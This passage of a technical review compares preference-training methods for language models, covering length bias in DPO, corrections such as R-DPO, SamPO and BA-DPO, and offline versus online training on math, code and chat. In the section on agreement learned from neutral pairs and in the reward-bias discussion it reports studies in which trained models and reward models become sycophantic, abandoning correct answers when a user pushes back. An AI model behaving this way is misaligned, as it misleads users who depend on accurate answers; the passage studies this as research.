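The loss is lowest at $m = \ln 4$, or 1.39, where it has fallen from 0.693 to 0.500. At $\beta = 0.1$, that margin corresponds to a gap of 13.9 nats, so the model would almost always write the longer response, just as DPO can turn a modest majority view into a near-certain answer.

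A real model learns about quality and length at the same time, but length is probably easier to learn. Length separates chosen from rejected responses in the same way on every topic, so the updates from thousands of pairs add up. Differences in quality are less consistent, since a sign error in one solution has little in common with a misread question in another.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can amplify a small length bias in the preference data. Chosen responses were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic HH, and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8B Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

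### How adding up tokens creates a length effect

Biased labels may not be the only cause of length bias. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss itself depends on length, because a response's gain $g(y)$ is a sum over its tokens. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02 nats. A 300-token response gains 6 nats and a 200-token response gains 4, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin moves by 0.2 in favour of the longer response. If the longer response is usually the chosen one, this lowers the loss.

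Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, draws 200 random tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. Averaging over tokens would also cancel the effect, but they chose sampling because it keeps the variation between tokens. They report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

If likelihood displacement instead lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats, the same sum is higher for the shorter response. In this example, DPO overestimates the reward of longer chosen responses, as Lu and colleagues expect, only while token probabilities are rising.

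### Balancing the pairs or correcting the loss

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. In the 80% example, discarding 60 of every 100 pairs would leave 20 in which the longer response won and 20 in which it lost, so length alone could no longer lower the loss. But this throws away most of the dataset, which is a serious drawback for hard math problems that already yield few pairs.

Park and colleagues changed the loss instead. They subtracted $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel as before, but the length terms remain, and the margin becomes

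$$m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big).$$

In R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, so its gradient weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. When Park and colleagues compared models that wrote equally long answers, with GPT-4 as judge, R-DPO had win rates up to about 20% higher than plain DPO.

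Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extended the idea to any feature that a program can detect in a response. Their margin is

$$m + \theta_k\,\big(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the bias of annotator $k$. Training estimates $\theta_k$ along with the model, or a single $\theta$ for everyone if the annotators' identities are unknown. In the 80% example, $\theta = 1.39$ accounts for the labels' preference for length, so the model doesn't have to favour longer responses itself.

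Ferrara and colleagues ran a test with biases of known size. They signed responses from UltraFeedback with first names typical of women or men, and of Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated annotators then relabelled the pairs. On average, they favoured women's names and Black names strongly enough to choose them about 73% of the time when quality was equal, although one group of 20 favoured white names.

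The reference models gave each kind of name about half the probability. Plain DPO raised the probability of a woman's name to 0.96 or 0.97 and that of a Black name to 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift on the two main models, with no loss in reward-model quality scores. However, it needs every biased feature to be specified. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected only for gender, they removed just 28% of the gender shift, and the probability of a Black name stayed at 0.99.

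The next experiment used preferences from real annotators in MultiPref. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. The table shows the average length of each trained model's answers. It also shows the accuracy gap, which is how much more accurately the model's margins predicted unseen labels when the responses differed clearly in length than when they didn't. A gap near zero suggests that the model isn't relying on length.

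| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B: tokens | Accuracy gap (points) | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. R-DPO removed more, but its negative gap means the model had begun to favour shorter responses. SamPO's answers were even longer than plain DPO's. Since SamPO equalises the number of tokens in the two sums, the labels were probably the main cause of the lengthening here.

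The right amount of correction is also uncertain, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels can't determine it, since a model that favours length, combined with unbiased annotators, fits them exactly as well as a neutral model with biased annotators. Training can arrive at either, depending partly on how fast the model learns. When they trained a small set of added parameters at four times the usual learning rate, the model absorbed more of the bias before $\theta$ could account for it, and the share of bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race.

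Formatting behaved differently from length. Annotators favoured responses with Markdown, the markup for headings and lists, about as strongly as they favoured longer ones. But plain DPO raised the share of Qwen's answers that used Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs. BA-DPO still reduced the accuracy gap for formatting on Qwen from 6.6 points to almost zero. R-DPO's published setting, four times stronger than the one in the table, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the Markdown share to 70%.

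Ferrara and colleagues didn't test math or code, where correcting for length could do harm. If correct solutions are longer because they include a check of the result, giving those pairs less weight would also make training less effective at teaching the model to check its results.

### Agreement learned from neutral pairs

A shortcut can also come from the models that wrote the responses, even if it isn't visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in OLMo 3, a model family with public training data and checkpoints. To measure one form of sycophancy, they asked the 7B model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, challenged each answer with one of 11 messages such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong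 answer.

Delta learning, which is known to improve reasoning, produced 125,000 of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from the outputs of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

| Training of OLMo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
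|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs, labels swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

Swapping the preference labels while keeping the same prompts and responses is the most direct test of the cause. The swap almost eliminated sycophancy, which had risen with the original labels. It isn't a practical remedy, though, because it trains the model towards the weaker teacher. Accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 56% after SFT to 39%, partly because many replies no longer contained a readable answer.

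Qwen3-32B itself gave in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B just 0.6%. The trained model became almost three times as sycophantic as the teacher it was meant to resemble. Blank and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between the teachers. The reward that best fits such labels is the log-ratio of the two teachers' probabilities, so a behaviour much more common in one than in the other can get a large reward even if it is rare in both.

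To test this explanation, they trained 15 models on different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The OLMo 2 teachers help separate sycophancy from size because the 7B model had a higher sycophancy rate than the 32B model. Preferring the 7B teacher's responses raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the 32B teacher's left it at 11.9%. The explanation is incomplete, because preferring the responses of the larger of two small Llama teachers raised the trained model's rate to 21.9%, even though the teachers' own rates were nearly equal, at 26% and 24%.

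The preference pairs don't appear to favour agreement. Only 4% had several turns, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which the user made a factual correction. A language model judge rated chosen responses as no more agreeable than rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Balancing the pairs by visible agreement would therefore achieve little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for sycophancy, based on the model's internal activations, didn't reduce it.

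Six other preference losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO on the full dataset. They included IPO (42.4%), which has a finite margin target, and SimPO (39.2%), which averages log-probabilities over tokens. SFT on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the rejected responses contributed much of DPO's increase.

A wider mix of teachers helped. GPT-judged pairs caused a much smaller rise, and in the *Tulu 3* recipe, whose pairs all came from a judged pool, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. The evidence covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question. The type of challenge also matters, and when the user named a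 specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO.

### Verbose pairs and a terse task

Style can also affect tasks that the pairs don't cover. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used 647 preference pairs about company filings, 549 to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 98 to test it. In 447 of the pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected response was a version of it with under about 100 words and no numbers, dates or section references. In the other 200, the chosen response was a correct tool call (a structured request to another program), and the rejected response sent the same request to the wrong tool.

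Yuan trained only a small set of added parameters, using DPO with length-averaged log-probabilities and a likelihood term. Without the averaging, the model could have satisfied all 447 style pairs through length alone. The table shows accuracy on three tasks of 160 questions each, averaged over eight runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
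| Extract the company, section and date | 97.5% | 97.0% | 94–100% |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | 93–97% |
| Reply with one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | 49–77% |

Yuan had decided in advance to count a task as preserved only if the data ruled out a change of 5 points or more. Extraction passed this test. Tool calls, which lost 3.5 points, narrowly failed, and labelling lost 30 points. By the end, the labelling model invented a label, such as one for total revenues in a particular quarter, in about 11% of its answers and chose the wrong valid label in another 26%. Most of the newly incorrect tool calls named the right tool but the wrong company. Both responses in a tool-call pair named the same company, so the comparison did not directly train the model to choose the right one.

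Some of the apparent damage was only a change of format. Midway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to have fallen to 62% under exact-match scoring, but it was 99% when the scorer accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same section.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removed the length shortcut but, as in the *ECHO* experiments, allowed them to change by very large amounts. The margin reached about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 14 nats per token. It was about 3 when Yuan measured it at higher numerical precision than the training used. At least 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely, while the chosen ones stayed near their starting probability. The log-probability of the correct answers to the test questions still fell, by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for labelling.

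Yuan suggests that labelling suffered most because a one-label answer is furthest from the long analyses in the style pairs. Three tasks are too few to establish this, particularly since extraction had no matching pairs either and was unharmed. All eight runs used the same model and mix of synthetic pairs, and none left out the likelihood term. That term trains the model to imitate long analyses, so it may have caused some of the damage, or it may have prevented worse.

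### Biases that also affect online training

Training on fresh samples doesn't remove a bias if the scores come from a reward model fitted to the same labels. Length, formatting and agreement can all mislead such a model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all five reward models in its tests favoured answers that agreed with the user, even on questions where they ranked the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. This bias resisted simple linear corrections, although the four newer reward models did much better than the oldest.

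A reward model that scores named behaviours separately makes such a bias easier to find. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one fitted to preferences from another model that followed written principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Replacing this weight with a penalty made the ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked the text.

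Correcting one bias during online training can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, and added a penalty for length. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence. The penalty probably discouraged hedging, which takes extra words. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it to another feature. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own answers.

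Summing over tokens creates a length effect only in losses like DPO's, because a reward model gives each response a single score. The contrast between two teachers could affect a reward model trained on the same pairs, but Blank and colleagues didn't test that.

An answer checker doesn't reward solutions for being long or agreeable, but training with one won't necessarily undo what a model has learned from preference pairs. After DPO, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its rate of switching to wrong answers stayed about the same, at 33.0%.

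## Offline pairs compared with training on fresh samples in math and code

Math and code should be good domains for comparing offline and online training because an answer checker applies the same standard to stored and new solutions. However, many comparisons, such as those between DPO on stored pairs and PPO on new samples, change both the loss function and the age of the training responses. A better offline loss might close DPO's performance gap with PPO if the loss causes it, but if the age of the data is the cause, DPO should catch up once it trains on fresh responses.

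### Competitive programming in 2024

Xu and colleagues, who also devised the three-response example, reported an early failure of offline DPO. They fine-tuned Code Llama models on competitive programming problems and then applied DPO or PPO. On the CodeContests dataset, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers used the tests in the problem statement to narrow these down to 10, then ran those 10 on hidden tests. The 34B model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT. PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterative DPO, which collects new pairs from the model between rounds, lowered it to 3.2%, and offline DPO lowered it to 0%.

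Within one pass through the data, the DPO-trained model stopped writing usable code. It solved no problems in 1,000 attempts at each, and Xu and colleagues saw many meaningless fragments in its output. The training pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own samples, and the loss had no likelihood term to hold up the probability of the correct ones. This shows that DPO can break a model under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how a stable DPO run would compare with PPO.

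The second dataset, APPS, included no incorrect programs, so Xu and colleagues used only iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs per problem, and unit tests sorted them into correct and incorrect. If all five failed, the researchers used the dataset's own solution as the chosen response. The table shows pass@5 at the three difficulty levels.

| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
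|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO made every model worse than it was after SFT. PPO did not improve the 7B model, but it improved the 13B model slightly and the 34B model substantially. Fresh samples alone therefore did not guarantee an improvement either.

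PPO also needed a lot of tuning. In its first configuration, with a batch size of 64, it cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. PPO made 16 passes through the problems, and Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. DPO made only one pass, because its performance was already getting worse. They also tried several batch sizes for DPO, and several values of $\beta$ on the 13B model. Across those values of $\beta$, DPO's average score stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%, compared with 14.1% to 15.1% for PPO.

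DPO and PPO also trained on different data. On hard problems, all five attempts would often fail, so many of DPO's chosen programs must have come from the dataset. PPO sampled new attempts at the same problems on each pass. DPO also depended far more than PPO on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues started from the pretrained 13B model instead of the fine-tuned one, DPO's average fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, and PPO's from 15.1% to 13.8%.

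The certainty of the labels probably doesn't explain the difference. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 0.1$. Its optimal policy therefore has a gap of 100 nats between correct and incorrect programs, which is in practice as extreme as DPO's infinite gap.

In dialogue, the methods ranked in the same order, but DPO improved on the SFT model. On Anthropic HH, average scores from an outside reward model were 0.532 after SFT, 0.611 after DPO, 0.678 after iterative DPO and 0.718 after PPO.

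### Changing how often the responses are refreshed

Lanchantin and colleagues' study of offline, semi-online and online training comes much closer to isolating the effect of the data's age. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For math, they sampled solutions to competition-style problems, checked the final answers, and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For open-ended instructions, they used prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The DPO runs differed mainly in $s$, the number of updates between refreshes.

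The table shows accuracy on three sets of math problems, followed by scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The math and chat columns come from separately trained models.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – | – |
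| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

On math, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. All the semi-online and online runs scored within 2 points of each other on Math500 and within 1 point on NuminaMath, whichever loss they used. Offline DPO scored 3.5 to 5 points lower than these runs on Math500. In this experiment, the age of the data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

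The two losses behaved alike because of how the online math run handled the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it along with the model that wrote the responses, so the policy and the reference model were identical at each update, as they are at the start of ordinary DPO. Every pair therefore had the same gradient weight, and a DPO update on one pair pointed in the same direction as a GRPO update on one correct and one incorrect solution, apart from GRPO's small KL penalty. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect solution brings it even closer to GRPO, but this made no substantial difference to the results.

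The refreshed reference model also complicates the comparison with offline DPO, which kept its original one. Each refresh returned the margins to 0 and restored the strength of the updates, so the semi-online and online runs could move further from the starting model. This may explain some of their lead on math. GRPO also kept its original reference model, but its KL weight of only 0.001 hardly restrained it.

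The gap between offline and online DPO was even larger on chat than on math, with all the chat DPO runs keeping the original reference model. Offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain on Math500 but only 24% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46% on Arena-Hard. Offline training therefore also falls behind on tasks without right and wrong answers. However, repetition may have widened the chat gap. Lanchantin and colleagues used just 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 pairs each, so each prompt was used about 48 times. Online training generated new responses on each pass, while offline training reused the same ones. The math runs, by contrast, drew on more than 250,000 problems.

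Fresh pairs also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. Adding a likelihood term, which helped a lot in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did not improve semi-online or online DPO on math. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen solutions' log-probabilities did not fall much in these runs, so the term had little to correct.

### Shuffling the data from an online run

Online and offline training differ in which responses the model sees and when it sees them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, so the loss could not cause a difference. Their four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the stored pairs in place of human judges,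 and the online runs learned from a smaller preference model trained on those labels.

They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has drifted further has had more opportunity to improve or deteriorate. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence and a higher peak on all four tasks, even though the comparison favoured offline training. They pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used one fixed configuration for the online runs.

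Next, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, so only the order differed. On three of the tasks, the shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, but on the general chat data it came much closer to the online result. Good coverage therefore isn't enough by itself. A pair that corrects a mistake the model makes late in training may help little, or even do harm, before the model starts making that mistake.

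Exact timing matters less. Performance held steady when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs mildly, and dropped as they shuffled them more. Lanchantin and colleagues' result at $s = 100$ fits this pattern.

Using better responses did not close the gap with online training either. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from a fully trained online policy, which wrote far better responses than the SFT model, and trained offline on those. The resulting model was only slightly better than the SFT model. The experiment may understate how much such pairs can help, because it doesn't seem to have included a round of SFT on the new responses first, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend for data from another model. Sampling the pairs from a model close to the starting policy did help.

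Offline training raised accuracy at ranking the stored pairs to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. As in the *ECHO* experiments, a model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs poorly predicted the quality of its own output.

Tang and colleagues used policies of 770 million parameters for most of this work and did not test math or code. They expected online training to have a clearer advantage if it could use the true reward, as it can with an answer checker. In their set-up, the online runs used only a learned approximation of the judge.

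### Which tasks gain from a model's own responses?

Some of the benefit is available without refreshing the samples during training. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two versions of UltraFeedback, one with responses from a pool of other models and one with responses sampled once from Llama itself. The same reward model chose the better and worse responses in both versions. Li and Khashabi then compared length-corrected win rates for each type of prompt in AlpacaEval 2.

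| Type of prompt | Change from using the model's own responses |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Math | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own responses help where answers are objectively right or wrong, while other models' responses help where people's tastes differ, perhaps because those responses are more varied. Longer outputs did not explain the difference. Half-and-half mixtures gave the best overall win rate (29.4%, against 27.3% for Llama's own responses and 27.9% for other models' responses).

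These win rates come from a language model judge, so a higher score on math prompts may reflect clearer explanations as well as more correct answers. Each prompt type also covers only part of one benchmark. The chat results above show the opposite pattern, since refreshing the responses helped a great deal on general instructions. The two findings are compatible if a single batch of the model's own responses lacks variety but repeated batches from a changing model don't.

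### Two comparisons from 2026

Recent models have less room to improve on older tests. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model already solved 94.0% of GSM8K. DPO and online GRPO made little difference, finishing at 94.2% and 93.7%. SFT lowered the score to 87.6%, and applying GRPO's loss to stored solutions lowered it to 87.3%.

On AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, online GRPO solved six (20.0%), the starting model five (16.7%) and DPO four (13.3%), differences too small to rank them. The drop from online to offline GRPO on GSM8K is much clearer, and it again suggests that the data was the cause, because the loss was nominally the same. DPO's stability is harder to interpret because it used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth as many examples as the other offline methods, so it may have changed the model less.

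*Aletheia* (2026) reports a more favourable result for offline pairs. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge whether code is correct. For DPO, they sampled 100 outputs per prompt from the starting models and scored them automatically. DPO and GRPO both had 781 updates with batches of 64. DPO performed strongly and rivalled online GRPO at the larger model sizes. Unlike Xu and colleagues' CodeContests pairs, these pairs resembled what the models would write anyway. The result may not carry over to writing code, which is a different task from judging it.

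### Checking can be easier than producing

The advantage of online training is puzzling when its rewards come from a model fitted to the same pairs that DPO uses. Sampling new responses adds no human judgements, and compressing the pairs into a reward model can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO end with the same policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the true optimum of each loss. This holds even if the pairs do not cover all responses.

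Experiments on Reddit summaries contradicted this prediction. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters beat human-written references 26.2% of the time after SFT and 49.7% after offline DPO. For online DPO, the SFT model generated 25 new summaries per prompt, and a reward model of the same size, trained on the original pairs, selected the best and worst. With the same loss and number of updates, online DPO won 56.1% of the time. Repeating the procedure starting from the offline DPO model gave a win rate of 59.3%, compared with 52.2% for a second pass of offline DPO.

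The proposed explanation is that checking a response can be simpler than producing one. In the earlier equation, $7x - 2(x-3) = 2x + 21$, confirming that $x = 5$ works takes one substitution, while finding it takes several steps. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules, a limited set of pairs may be enough to train a model to evaluate responses adequately but not to generate them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple evaluator, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well by coincidence.

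Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than DPO policies of the same size did. The abstract *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also reports that writing good answers is harder than recognising them, and that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit.

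The two strongest tests removed the gap in difficulty between judging a summary and producing one. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to produce than to judge. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was the word overlap with a hidden human summary. Judging a summary then requires knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for the offline model it started from.

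The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement and fewer ways for a policy to drift. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries and may have been inaccurate, in which case online training would fail under almost any theory.

The account also does not fit neatly with math and code tasks that have an answer checker. There is no judge to learn, and each check of a new solution adds information that the stored pairs did not contain. Online training may win in this setting because it gets more labels, including labels for the mistakes the model currently makes. Checking a solution is still easier than producing one, but here that matters because it makes the extra labels easy to get.

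### When reward-based training and DPO diverge

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that both models can express what they need to. They asked which method achieves the higher average reward after subtracting the KL penalty, given unlimited pairs sampled from the reference model.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
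|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

An answer checker supplies the true reward in math and code, so only the first two rows apply, and DPO does not outperform RLHF in either. In the second row, even online DPO may not match RLHF. In the last row, if the two models can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

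Shi and colleagues also explain why the policy's task is harder than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token, so its probabilities must reflect what is likely to follow. Suppose a problem has two possible openings, and the reference model goes on to a correct answer 50% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the first opening to about five times their value in the reference model. DPO therefore has to learn how often the reference model succeeds after each opening, which depends on that model's behavior as well as on the reward.

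With limited data, this extra burden can be costly. In a two-token example, each response has $d$ features, but the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. (This is a different sense of "sparse" from feedback that comes only at the end.) With $n$ pairs, the squared error in the estimated reward differences is

$$\text{at most of the order of } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}} \text{ for a reward model} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{at least of the order of } \frac{d}{n} \text{ for DPO}.$$

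The reward model can take advantage of most features being irrelevant, but DPO can't because the expected future reward mixes in the other features. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 pairs, the theorem's expressions for the reward model and DPO are 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constant factors. They are equal at about 1.1 million pairs, and beyond that the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the reward model.

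Experiments with GPT-2 Large on safety data agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers but used the true reward, and DPO did better when the reward model was weak. Reward models also learned more than DPO from datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs.

These theorems show that a gap can exist, but not that it usually does. The two-token result also assumes a special linear model and fixes one of its parameters in advance. Shi and colleagues cite the APPS scores as support for the second row, but that comparison also changed the data, the number of passes and the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues' math results are a more direct test, since GRPO and online DPO both used the true reward. The two methods performed about equally well, which suggests that the 8B policy's limits did not noticeably disadvantage DPO there.

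### What fresh samples cost

Offline training can generate its samples once and reuse them in every later run, even one that only tests a new learning rate, while online training has to generate new responses each time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs for generation and 32 for training. Generating offline data can also take a lot of compute, as in *Aletheia*, which used 100 samples per prompt. Offline training can still be much faster overall, as Future Policy Approximation was on Math500.

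Online training is slow largely because the generator and the trainer wait for each other. If the responses must come from the latest model, the trainer can't begin an update until the generator has finished, and the generator can't begin the next batch until it has the new weights. With $s = 100$ and batches of 64 problems, one version of the model can work on 6,400 problems in parallel before it needs new weights. This keeps more of the hardware busy, and the benefit grows with model size, but the number of samples stays the same. DPO also needs less memory per update than GRPO because it trains on two responses per problem, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' main GRPO run used eight. DPO may still have to sample more than two responses to find a correct one and an incorrect one.

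Online runs are also harder to keep stable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO suddenly diverge, and had to change an optimiser setting to reduce the problem. Online DPO on math could also collapse into very short responses if the reference model was not refreshed. In the semi-online and online math runs, the entropy of the model's next-token choices fell sharply, meaning the solutions became less varied. A penalty designed to prevent this did not work reliably.

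The other requirement of online training is a checker that can judge every new sample throughout training. For offline pairs, an expert can judge each solution once, or the dataset may already include the verdicts. Lanchantin and colleagues left out proof problems, because matching a final answer can't verify a proof, and multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right answer.

A learned reward model can score responses when no answer checker is available, but fresh samples don't make up for a reward that fails to measure correctness. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, with a reward model as judge, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. It reached 57.3% when they trained on chat and math prompts together and used the answer checker to score the math.

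## When offline pairs do improve reasoning

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes how Alibaba used offline DPO specifically to make its models' answers correct more often. This was the first of two reinforcement learning stages, and it covered math, coding, logic and precise instructions, where right answers exist but a learned reward model has trouble recognising them. The SFT model wrote new responses, and the team checked them by running code or matching answers, with some human review. Each preference pair used a response that passed as the chosen one and a response that failed as the rejected one. After one pass of DPO over about 150,000 pairs, the team ran GRPO with a reward model that scored qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness.

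Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose training included an offline DPO stage, solved 75.5% of MATH problems. An offline stage is therefore compatible with strong math performance, but the score reflects every stage of training, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

### One round and six rounds on Qwen2.5

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured that contribution on public base models in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They sampled eight solutions from each model for every problem in the MATH training set and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They then ran one round of plain DPO, without the likelihood term that helped Llama-2-70B-Chat. The table shows average accuracy on four math tests, then pass@1 and pass@8 on MATH-500, one of the four.

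| Model | Average | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% → 63.0% | 64.2% → 74.2% | 87.8% → 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0% → 53.7% | 61.2% → 63.8% | 81.4% → 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (after SFT) | 25.4% → 25.7% | 21.6% → 20.0% | 48.2% → 48.4% |

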